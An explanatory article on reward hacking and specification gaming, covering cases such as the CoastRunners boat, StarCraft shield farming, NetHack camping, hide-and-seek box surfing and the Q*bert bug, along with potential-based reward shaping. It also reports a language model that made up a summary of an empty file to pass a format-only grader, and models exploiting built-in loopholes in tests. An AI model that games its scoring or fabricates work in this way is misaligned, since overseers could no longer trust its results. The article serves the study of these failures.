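# How trained agents exploit games and simulators, and how image classifiers are trained against adversarial inputs

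## How agents and image classifiers are trained, and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. It has produced agents that beat the best human players at Go, but also many that earn high scores in unintended ways, such as collecting points without finishing the game or using a bug in the simulated physics. Image classifiers learn from labelled pictures instead of scores, and they have a related weakness. A well-chosen alteration to a picture, too faint for a person to notice, can change the classifier's answer.

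Explanations of these failures are of two kinds. A specification failure occurs when the designers ask for the wrong thing and get it. A generalisation failure occurs when they ask for the right thing, but what the system learns does not carry over to situations unlike its training. The distinction matters in practice because correcting the reward does not help an agent that learned the wrong goal from a reward that was already correct.

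### Learning from reward

Pong, a table-tennis video game from 1972, is simple enough to show all the parts of reinforcement learning. Two players slide rackets up and down the screen, and the first to reach 21 points wins. *Tutorial Policy Gradients Deep RL with Pong from Scratch*, by the programmer 8bitmp3, uses the game to teach the method, and Karpathy wrote a short, much-copied program that learns to play it from the screen alone.

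At each moment, the game's state consists of the positions of the ball and the rackets and the direction the ball is heading. The agent receives this as an image, which Karpathy's program shrinks to a grid of 80 by 80 pixels, and picks an action, up or down. The game then moves on and returns a reward, a number that is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 otherwise. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, which is the game and the code that connects the agent to it. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. Here the policy is a neural network, in effect a large formula with many adjustable numbers, that outputs a probability for each move.

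In the notation of *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards. Karpathy sets it at 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. At that rate, a loop that yields one point every 20 steps forever is worth about 4.5 points at the start, while a single reward of 100 points after 500 steps is worth about 0.7. An agent that keeps circling for small rewards may therefore be correctly maximizing its discounted reward.

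Nobody tells the agent which moves were good. It starts with more or less random play, and after every ten games Karpathy's program adjusts the network. For each move it works out the discounted return that followed. It then makes moves with high returns after them more probable, and moves with low returns after them less probable. In its simplest form the adjustment is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

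where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $G_t$ for the return from step $t$ onwards and $\alpha$ for a small step size. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ denotes a gradient, a list showing how much a quantity would change if each number in $\theta$ rose slightly.

This rule does not depend on why a move worked. If the racket twitches uselessly just before a winning shot, the twitch gets credit along with the shot. Over thousands of games, that credit averages out because the twitch precedes losing points about as often as winning ones. But any behavior that reliably precedes reward is strengthened, whether or not the designer intended it. Conversely, if a simulated robot walks perfectly for ten seconds, then falls and loses points by thrashing about for the rest of the trial, the low return counts against the good steps too. Partly for this reason, designers of walking tasks often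 end the trial when the robot's body drops below a set height.

### Learning from labels

An image classifier is easier to train than an agent because it doesn't have to explore, and its answers don't affect which pictures come next. The training data are pictures that people have labeled, for example as "dog" or "school bus". The network takes in a picture's pixel values and gives a probability for every possible label. A formula called the loss then measures how wrong the network was. The loss is usually $-\log p$, where $p is the probability the network gave to the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1. For each batch of pictures, training computes the gradient of the loss and moves every number in the network a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

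To test whether the network can label pictures it was not trained on, researchers hold some pictures back from training. The share of these that the network labels correctly is called its test accuracy. The held-back pictures normally come from the same source as the training pictures, so a high test accuracy is good evidence that the network will do well on similar pictures, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on pictures someone has chosen or altered to make it fail.

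### Where a failure can lie

In Pong, the reward matches the aim because the only aim is to win points, but this is true of few tasks. The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the measurable score they use in its place during training.

NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, shows why designers accept proxies. A player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and climbing back out, but agents manage this so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for winning alone. Researchers therefore usually train them on the game's score, which also goes up for killing monsters and collecting gold. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. This general pattern is known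 as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The most obvious source of failure is the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the red block upside down instead. In the best-known case of the same fault, a racing boat circles for bonus points and never finishes the race.

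The fault can also be in the environment's code. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, agents rode on top of boxes because the physics engine let them propel themselves without touching the ground.

A model can also go wrong on unusual inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong, such as a photograph with faint, carefully calculated noise added.

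An agent can learn the wrong goal in training and keep pursuing it in a new situation. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin was at the far right of every training level. When researchers moved the coin, agents ran and jumped as well as before but went past it to the right-hand end of the level.

A rough way to tell these cases apart is to check what score the bad behaviour would get. The upturned Lego block scores well, so the problem is in what the designers asked for. Running past the coin earns nothing and the doctored photograph produces a large loss, so the problem in both cases is generalisation. Riding on boxes also scores well, but the reward for finding the hiders is sensible, and the fault is in the simulated world.

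These categories are less distinct than this suggests. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases into flawed rewards and flawed environments, but concede that the line between them is fuzzy. In one of their examples, agents in the strategy game StarCraft II ran out of bounds so that the game's built-in computer player would take over and fight for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary code, so it counts as an environment flaw. Dharna and colleagues remark that it would have counted as a reward flaw if the researchers had added a penalty instead. Because the classification depends on which fix someone chose, it is not a good guide to causes.

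Krakovna and colleagues avoid that difficulty by counting the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. But the CoinRun failure might then count as a specification error too, since someone chose levels with the coin always on the right. The distinction between specification and generalisation errors is even less clear when the reward is learned. When designers train a network to predict human judgments and use its predictions as the reward, the network can generalise poorly to behaviour that wasn't in its training data. Its generalisation error is then a specification error for the agent trained on that reward.

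### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The two terms mean nearly the same thing, and Dharna and colleagues treat them as names for one phenomenon.

Other writers distinguish specification gaming from reward hacking, but in different ways. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) connect reward hacking with training, where an agent learns to exploit a faulty reward, and use "deployment-time specification gaming" for what a finished model does when given a task. They add in a footnote that many people use "reward hacking" for both. One of their tests shows why a separate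 term is useful. A language model had to summarise several articles, one of the files was empty, and the model made up a summary because the grading program checked only the format. No reward was training the model at that point, so strictly speaking it had no reward to hack. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats the difference as one of emphasis and describes reward hacking as the closely related behaviour of exploiting the scoring mechanism itself, such as a set of software tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives "wire-heading" as another name for reward hacking, although many authors keep that word for an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering and discuss it as a separate problem.

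All of these definitions depend on what the designers intended, which makes it hard to separate an exploit from an inventive solution. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played an unconventional move that helped it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The robot arm's trick with the Lego block was also an unexpected way to get a high score. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on a single spectrum and say they have no objective way to distinguish them. They add that an exploit is a good sign for someone testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm has found a new way to achieve its objective. They attribute the problem to the specification and expect the specification to matter more as algorithms improve, since a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

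### Three meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" has three easily confused uses in this field. One is adversarial training, which defends classifiers against attacks. During training, the designers keep altering pictures to fool the current network and train it to label the altered pictures correctly.

A generative adversarial network is designed to generate convincing synthetic data, such as pictures. One network, the generator, produces pictures, and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each improves by training against the other. This training does not make an ordinary classifier harder to fool.

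Agents can also train against opponents. In self-play, the method used to train AlphaGo's successors, an agent plays against copies of itself. An adversarial policy is instead trained to defeat a fixed opponent, called the victim, by provoking its mistakes.

### The collected cases

Much of what people know about exploits comes from three collections. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, combined several older lists into a public one that anyone could add to through a submission form. It began with 30 examples, and by April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60. She includes only behaviour that is clearly a hack, not solutions that are merely odd or poor.

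Lehman and colleagues gathered their cases from digital evolution, a relative of reinforcement learning in which programs are copied with random changes and the ones that score best on a "fitness function" get the most offspring. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32. Two of their four categories cover exploits, either of fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing or of bugs the programmers hadn't yet found. In one case, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed the test because it contained nothing out of order.

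Dharna and colleagues published a sequel in August 2026 that covers machine learning as a whole. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 are newly documented and ten come from the public record. Eight appear under superhuman play and scientific discovery, so not all 26 are failures, though some of those eight also include an exploit.

The three totals cannot simply be added up, because the boat and several other famous cases appear more than once. Krakovna's list drew on the collection by Lehman and colleagues, and Krakovna, Lehman and Clune all helped to write the 2026 paper.

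The collections do show that exploits happen under very different training methods. An evolutionary algorithm produced a six-legged robot that moved upside down without using its feet, and years later reinforcement learning produced a humanoid that slid along on its hips. Dharna and colleagues infer that reward hacking is not specific to any one algorithm, and a handful of well-documented cases is enough to support that inference.

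Lehman and colleagues also call unexpected behaviour "commonplace in modern AI", but anecdotes are the wrong kind of evidence for how common something is. Nobody knows how many training runs the 26 stories were drawn from. The organisers asked for cases that had surprised people, especially ones that might seem unsafe, and approached some researchers because they had already heard a good story from them. This favours striking cases, and Lehman and colleagues themselves describe their selection as "greatest hits".

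Collections of exploits are also biased in the other direction, because they omit cases that were never published or never noticed. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix it and report only the experiment that finally worked, so most cases are never published. Exploits can also go unnoticed. In the StarCraft II experiments, rewards were rising and the team believed that training was going to plan until they watched what the agents were doing. It is hard to say which bias is larger. Lehman and colleagues leave the question of how common exploits are to future work and suggest a survey.

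To measure how often models exploit loopholes, researchers have to fix the tasks in advance and count. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this for language models in eight settings, each with a loophole they had built in. Every leading model they tested exploited the loophole at least some of the time in most of the settings. These figures measure how often models exploit a loophole within easy reach, not how often ordinary training tasks contain one.

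## Reward functions that pay for the wrong behaviour

Some agents follow all the rules of their game and exploit no bugs, but still fail because the reward function reinforces something other than what the designers want. The clearest cases come from games whose scores seemed like sensible rewards.

### The CoastRunners boat race

CoastRunners is a web game in which boats race round a course. Most people think the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets laid out beside the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

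OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the course, the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle there, timing each pass to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Even so, its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat can get by completing the course in the normal way.

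Because discounting favours small, frequent rewards over a distant one, even a bonus for finishing might not have helped. Some invented numbers show how large it would have to be. Suppose that a lap of the lagoon takes 60 steps and pays three points at the end, that the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, and that the boat could instead finish the race in 300 steps for a bonus of 10. Circling forever is then worth

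$$3\gamma^{60} + 3\gamma^{120} + 3\gamma^{180} + \dots = \frac{3\gamma^{60}}{1-\gamma^{60}} \approx 3.6$$

while finishing is worth $10\gamma^{300}$, or about 0.5. The bonus would have to exceed about 74 before finishing paid.

Making the agent more patient by raising its discount factor does not reliably solve the problem, because this increases the value of every future lap as well as the value of the finish. With the same invented numbers, the bonus would have to exceed about 65 at a discount factor of 0.999 and about 514 at 0.9999.

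A small change to the game, however, could make finishing the better choice. Suppose the targets took 600 steps to reappear. Hitting them once and then heading for the finish would be worth about 1.9, while waiting in the lagoon for them to return would be worth about 1.6. The agent would now do best to finish, even for a bonus of 10. Both versions of the game give the same points for the same events, and only the timing differs, so nobody can tell whether a reward function is good without looking at its environment. Dharna and colleagues draw the same lesson, and doubt that the boat would have learned to circle on a track with no lagoon or with the targets in slightly different places.

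OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom would head for the finish, or having people rate its attempts. Agents can also exploit rewards learned from human judgment, however. OpenAI also suggested inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but warned that this could go wrong. If most racing games penalise leaving the road only slightly, an agent might treat it as unimportant in a new setting where the stakes are much higher.

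### Damage that heals

The StarCraft II agents that ran out of bounds were playing in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 small battles that researchers use to test whether agents can learn to cooperate. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in computer player controls the other side.

In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), the aim is to win as many battles as possible, and one of the available rewards matches it by giving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But wins are rare early in training, and *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls learning from wins and losses alone prohibitively hard in most of the battles. The default reward therefore also gives points for damage and kills. *Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2021) lists the values as 1 per point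 of damage, 10 per enemy killed and 200 for a win.

Protoss units in StarCraft II have shields that absorb damage and slowly recharge. SMAC's reward counted damage to shields like any other damage, so agents could earn points from the same shield repeatedly. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on SMAC, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents spared Protoss units they could have killed, let the shields recover and then attacked again.

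*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by a separate team, reports the same behaviour in tests of a learning algorithm called MA-Trace and shows when in training it appeared. MA-Trace mastered every battle except one, in which three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which are much stronger at close range. All eight units are Protoss. The Stalkers can win by shooting, retreating when the Zealots get close, and shooting again. After a short period of training they won almost every time, but then their total reward climbed quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. Lack of skill doesn't explain the failure, because the agents had already learned how to win.

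A bonus of 200 for winning may not prevent this, because MA-Trace used a discount factor of 0.99. At that rate, 200 points now are worth the same as two points of damage at every step of a battle that never ends.

Dharna and colleagues report, without giving details, that the SMAC designers patched the exploit, but the MA-Trace agents could still farm shields in 2021. Going back to rewarding only wins would remove the incentive, but it would make most of the battles too hard to learn. A less drastic fix would be to subtract points whenever a shield regenerates. The theory of reward shaping, described below, explains why that should work.

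### A score that is not progress

As the agents that stayed on the early levels showed, NetHack's score can rise without bringing a player any closer to winning.

Researchers train and test agents on NetHack through the NetHack Learning Environment, which gives programs access to the full game. Each game takes place in a newly generated dungeon, and a winning game lasts hundreds of thousands of steps. Among human players, the score is a fair but imprecise guide to good play. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports an average score of 6.98 million in a sample of 20,000 winning games by human players. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can.

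Hambro and colleagues' 2021 NetHack competition ranked entries by number of wins, with median score as the first tie-break. No entry came close to winning a game, so the median score decided the order. The starting character changed from game to game, and some characters, such as the Tourist and the Healer, are much weaker. To raise its median, a team had to do better with the weak characters, and several teams did so by keeping their agents on the top levels of the dungeon, away from the more dangerous monsters. This probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because an agent that doesn't explore soon runs out of food. The top entry's median score was 5,300, only just above what players consider a beginner's score.

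Dharna and colleagues write that the agents *learned* to camp on the early levels, but Hambro and colleagues call the restriction intentional, and their account suggests that people chose it at least some of the time. The three best entries overall were hand-written programs that learned nothing. RAPH, the winner among entries that used neural networks, was one of the two entries that Hambro and colleagues single out for staying on the first level. Its network controlled only the fighting, and hand-written rules decided where to go. The camping is therefore good evidence that the score was a poor target, since human programmers aiming at it also gave up on winning, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning does.

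Hambro and colleagues recommended that future competitions use a measure closer to real progress, perhaps one based on a list of achievements. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, introduced such a measure. It uses records of human games to estimate the probability that a player who has reached a given dungeon level or experience level goes on to win, and credits the agent with the higher of the two probabilities. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses this as its main measure of progress in NetHack, although the reward in its version of the task is still the change in score.

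The new measure also has a loophole. An agent that rushed downstairs with no equipment would get the same credit as a player who arrived well prepared, although the agent would have almost no chance of winning. This matters little while researchers only use the measure to report results, but it would matter more if they started training agents on it.

### Rewards for novelty

Designers sometimes reward an agent just for finding something new, in the hope that exploration will lead it to the rewards they care about. Pokémon Red, a role-playing game for the Game Boy, seems to need this kind of reward because an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a significant one, such as a badge for beating a gym leader. Until then, it receives no signal that walking out of town was a step towards the badge.

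Peter Whidden, a programmer who trained an agent on the game, therefore rewarded it for seeing new screens. His program stored shrunken screenshots and compared the current screen with them at every step. If none was similar enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

At first this worked well, and the agent quickly left the starting room and went outdoors. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters walked about. Each new combination of these movements could count as a new screen. If ten objects moved independently and had four positions each, they could produce about a million different pictures. Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that watching the flowers and waves satisfied the objective better than "embarking on a journey".

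A curious agent could get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because the static is always new even though there is nothing to learn from it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. The agent then explored the rest of the map. If the threshold were too high, though, a new place that resembled an old one would earn nothing. In a later version, Whidden rewarded the agent for reaching new map coordinates instead of comparing screens.

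Dharna and colleagues attribute the trap to the combination of a reward for novelty, random animations and an agent that sees raw pixels. An agent that received only the information "there are flowers here" would not have got stuck in this way, although they warn that it might find some other endless source of novelty. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Whidden co-wrote, that agents also exploited some of the extra rewards meant to guide them.

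### Bonuses that an agent cannot farm

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards, such as the points for damage in SMAC, to guide an agent towards a goal. According to Booth, Knox and colleagues, experts usually design these rewards by trial and error.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes an early example of a reward function that rewarded the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted to train an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned points on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

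Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example of the problem. A bicycle moves along a row of positions, losing 1 point for every step and earning 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds a shaping reward of 3 points for each step forward. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point every time. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough earns more than it would by going to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, going forward and back loses 2 points, the same as without shaping.

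Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer first gives every state $s$ a number $\phi(s)$, called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. For the bicycle it could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus of

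$$F(s, s') = \gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with these bonuses if and only if it is optimal without them.

Adding up the bonuses shows why. Over the first $T$ steps, with each bonus discounted in the usual way, the total is

$$\big(\gamma\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\phi(s_2) - \phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to its two ends. If the agent goes round a loop and returns to where it started, $s_T = s_0$. Without discounting, $\gamma = 1$, so the two ends cancel and the agent earns nothing from the loop.

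With discounting, a single loop leaves a small remainder, but it makes no difference in the long run. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero, so if the potentials are bounded, the total shaping reward approaches $-\phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the agent started, so every policy receives the same total, and adding the same constant to every policy's return can't change which one is best. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero for this argument to hold.

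The StarCraft shield exploit can be fixed the same way, by setting the potential to minus the total health and shields of the enemy units. The agent then earns points for damage, which raises the potential, and loses the same number when shields regrow and lower it, apart from a small correction for discounting. The agent would therefore gain nothing by letting a shield recover to shoot at it again.

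Ng and colleagues also proved that if a designer knows nothing about how the environment works, bonuses of this form are the only ones certain to be safe. Any other bonus makes a worse policy optimal in at least some environments, though it may be harmless in the one the designer is using.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not whether the agent will find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) considers algorithms that keep a running estimate of the expected return from each action in each state. It proves that paying them potential-based bonuses has the same effect on learning as adding $\phi(s)$ to their initial estimates. The potential is therefore an initial guess, which experience can correct. The ideal guess is the return that the best policy would get from each state, and a bad one can greatly slow learning. If the initial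 estimates are too low, the time the agent needs to reach the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

### When the reward underneath is wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the designer's original reward, even if that reward is bad. Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets in CoastRunners as shaping rewards that were not potential-based. That makes sense if finishing the race was the real reward and the targets were only there to help. But according to OpenAI, the points for targets were the score, and the game did not directly reward progress along the course. If so, circling was a better policy than finishing under the original reward, and adding a potential-based bonus would not have changed that.

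The NetHack reward has a similar problem. When an agent receives every change in its score as a reward, its undiscounted rewards add up to its final score, which is the wrong target. The rewards do telescope, as potential-based bonuses do, so the agent can't earn anything by letting its score fall and rise again.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a wrong base reward directly. A simulated cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward counts the squares that look clean to a simple sensor, including covered ones, while the true objective counts only dirt that reaches the bin. Osei added potential-based bonuses for approaching the dirt and the bin. After 500 practice runs, the agent covered two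 patches of dirt and delivered none. Its proxy reward was 23 out of a possible 24, and its true reward was 0. A hand-written program that took dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the proxy over 20 layouts, so the proxy gave the agent almost no reason to deliver dirt rather than cover it.

Osei then penalised the agent for covering dirt and for still holding dirt at the end of a run. The retrained agent got the same proxy reward of 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. The improvement can't be attributed to the penalties alone, because this agent also had demonstrations of proper cleaning and 300 more practice runs. Choosing the penalties also required knowing in advance how the agent could exploit the reward. OpenAI did not know the agent could exploit the lagoon when it chose the score as its reward.

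## Bugs and gaps in games and physics simulators

A sensible reward can still fail if the environment allows something its designers thought impossible. For example, rewarding a simulated robot for the distance it covers is reasonable if it has to push against the ground to move, but not if it can also travel by sinking into the floor and bouncing out with more energy than it had before.

### How simulated physics goes wrong

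A physics engine is the part of a simulator that calculates how objects move. Real objects move continuously, but the engine works in short time steps. At each step it adds up the forces on every object and updates the object's speed and position. The simplest way to do this, the Euler method, uses the speed and force at the start of a step for the whole step.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator first used the Euler method, which was accurate enough for ordinary swimming. Its errors built up when the creatures moved faster, and some swam at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies.

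A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows where the extra energy comes from. If $x$ is its position, $v$ its velocity and $h$ the length of a step, the Euler method calculates the new values from the old ones like this:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + hv, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v - h\omega^2 x$$

Here $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of bounces per second. The weight's energy is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2$, which is constant in reality. Putting in the new values shows that each simulated step multiplies it by $1 + h^2\omega^2$. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy every second, which is easy to miss. If it bounces 20 times a second, its energy grows by a factor of about six million every second. The error that Sims's creatures exploited also grew with the speed of the movement, although the creatures were not frictionless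 springs.

Contact between objects is a second weak point. If an engine checks for collisions only once per step, a falling foot may already be inside the ground when the engine detects the contact. The engine then applies a force to push the foot out. A foot moving down at 2 metres per second sinks at most 2 millimetres in a 1-millisecond step, but up to 4 centimetres in a 20-millisecond step. If the overlap is deep, this force can give the foot more energy than it lost in landing.

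Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the engine pushed them out, and the resulting vibration moved the robots quickly across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum number of cells, added damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step. Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different collision bug, which threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way.

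Computers also have a largest number they can store. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. It had to stop the plane without putting too much force on the plane, the cable or the pilot. Nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspicious. They were braking so hard that the calculated force overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, just as a mechanical mileage counter rolls over to zero after its highest reading.

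Some odd creatures exploit the scoring rather than an error in the physics. When Sims rewarded average speed over the ground during ten seconds of life, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them turning a somersault to go further. A real tower would fall the same way, so he fixed the scoring instead, by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used self-play to train teams of one to three hiders against teams of one to three seekers. The agents moved around an arena with walls, boxes and ramps, simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. They could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40%. At each step after that,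 the hiders got a reward of +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite reward. The agents got no reward for touching the objects.

An early version of OpenAI's hide-and-seek game had an endless floor. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so that they always won. Packt Hub, a trade site that summarised OpenAI's descriptions at the time, says the hiders ran off with a box, and only "in rare cases". Both accounts describe the same flaw, which is that the game didn't penalise hiders for running far away, and they had a head start. The designers added walls around the arena and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

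With the boundary in place, the agents went through six stages. At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. Only 10 million games later, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building anything.

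Baker and colleagues expected that to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers started taking a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing the ramp to get onto the box, and riding it to the fort. The researchers call this box surfing.

Box surfing works because an agent's movement action applies a force directly to its body, whether or not it is touching the ground, and grabbing an object ties the agent to it. A person standing on a crate can't drag it along by pulling it, because their feet push the crate the other way just as hard. In the simulator, moving the agent puts no opposing force on the box, so the agent and the box slide off together.

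Baker and colleagues left the flaw in, and in the sixth stage the hiders learned to counter it by locking every box before building the fort. Teams of one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock all the boxes, and the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned this defence.

The agents also exploited the way MuJoCo handles contact. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner of the arena at a particular angle, so that the ramps went through the wall and the seekers couldn't use them. The ramp probably overlapped the wall so far that the engine, in correcting the overlap, pushed it out on the far side. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at a particular angle. OpenAI remarks that agents quite often find ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine, and Baker and colleagues leave designing environments without such exploits to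 future research.

A variant of the game had a gap in its rules instead of its physics. The seekers had to collect food and the hiders had to protect it, and Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. The seekers couldn't move during the preparation phase, but the rules didn't prevent the hiders from moving them, so the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. This surprised the researchers just as much as the exploits did, but they describe it as an efficient strategy.

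### Walking without feet

Some environments allow behaviour that seems impossible in them. Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after breaking a leg, so they used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites to build a large collection of gaits in simulation. The algorithm grouped gaits by the percentage of time each foot touched the ground and searched for the fastest gait for each combination of percentages. The researchers assumed that no gait could have all six feet at 0%, but the algorithm found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

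Sumeet Batra and his colleagues got a similar result in 2024 with a humanoid, after removing the usual height limit to see what would happen. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its hands and upper body in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

Neither gait depends on a known error in the physics. The researchers were wrong to believe that walking requires feet. Lehman and colleagues class the elbow-walker as a valid solution that exceeded expectations, while Dharna and colleagues class the humanoid's gait as an exploit of a weak environment. Calling it an exploit seems harsh, since Batra's team had asked for as many different gaits as possible and had removed the rule against falling. By contrast, Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because of a simulator bug.

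### Bugs in video games

Video games have the same weaknesses, and some of their bugs have gone unnoticed for decades. In the arcade game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while enemies chase them. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used an evolution strategy from the 1970s to train networks to play the Atari version. In each round, the strategy made 798 copies of a network, added random noise to their weights, had each copy play the game, and combined the best 50 into the next network. It compares only final scores, so it doesn't give credit to individual moves.

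One network learned to stand near the edge of the pyramid until an enemy was next to it and then jump off. The enemy followed and died, which earned points, and the agent kept repeating this. Published accounts differ on why it could continue. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points for a new one, which would mean it was farming points within the rules. Lehman and colleagues write that the game failed to count the jump as a lost life, which would be a bug. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both accounts, so it is hard to say which to believe.

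The other exploit was certainly a bug. The agent completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms started blinking and the game kept adding points, almost a million by the time limit, without moving on to the second level. The previous best score was about 24,000, and the game's counter only goes up to 99,999. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know what causes the bug. The original developers of Q\*bert had not heard of it either, though they had made a different version of the game.

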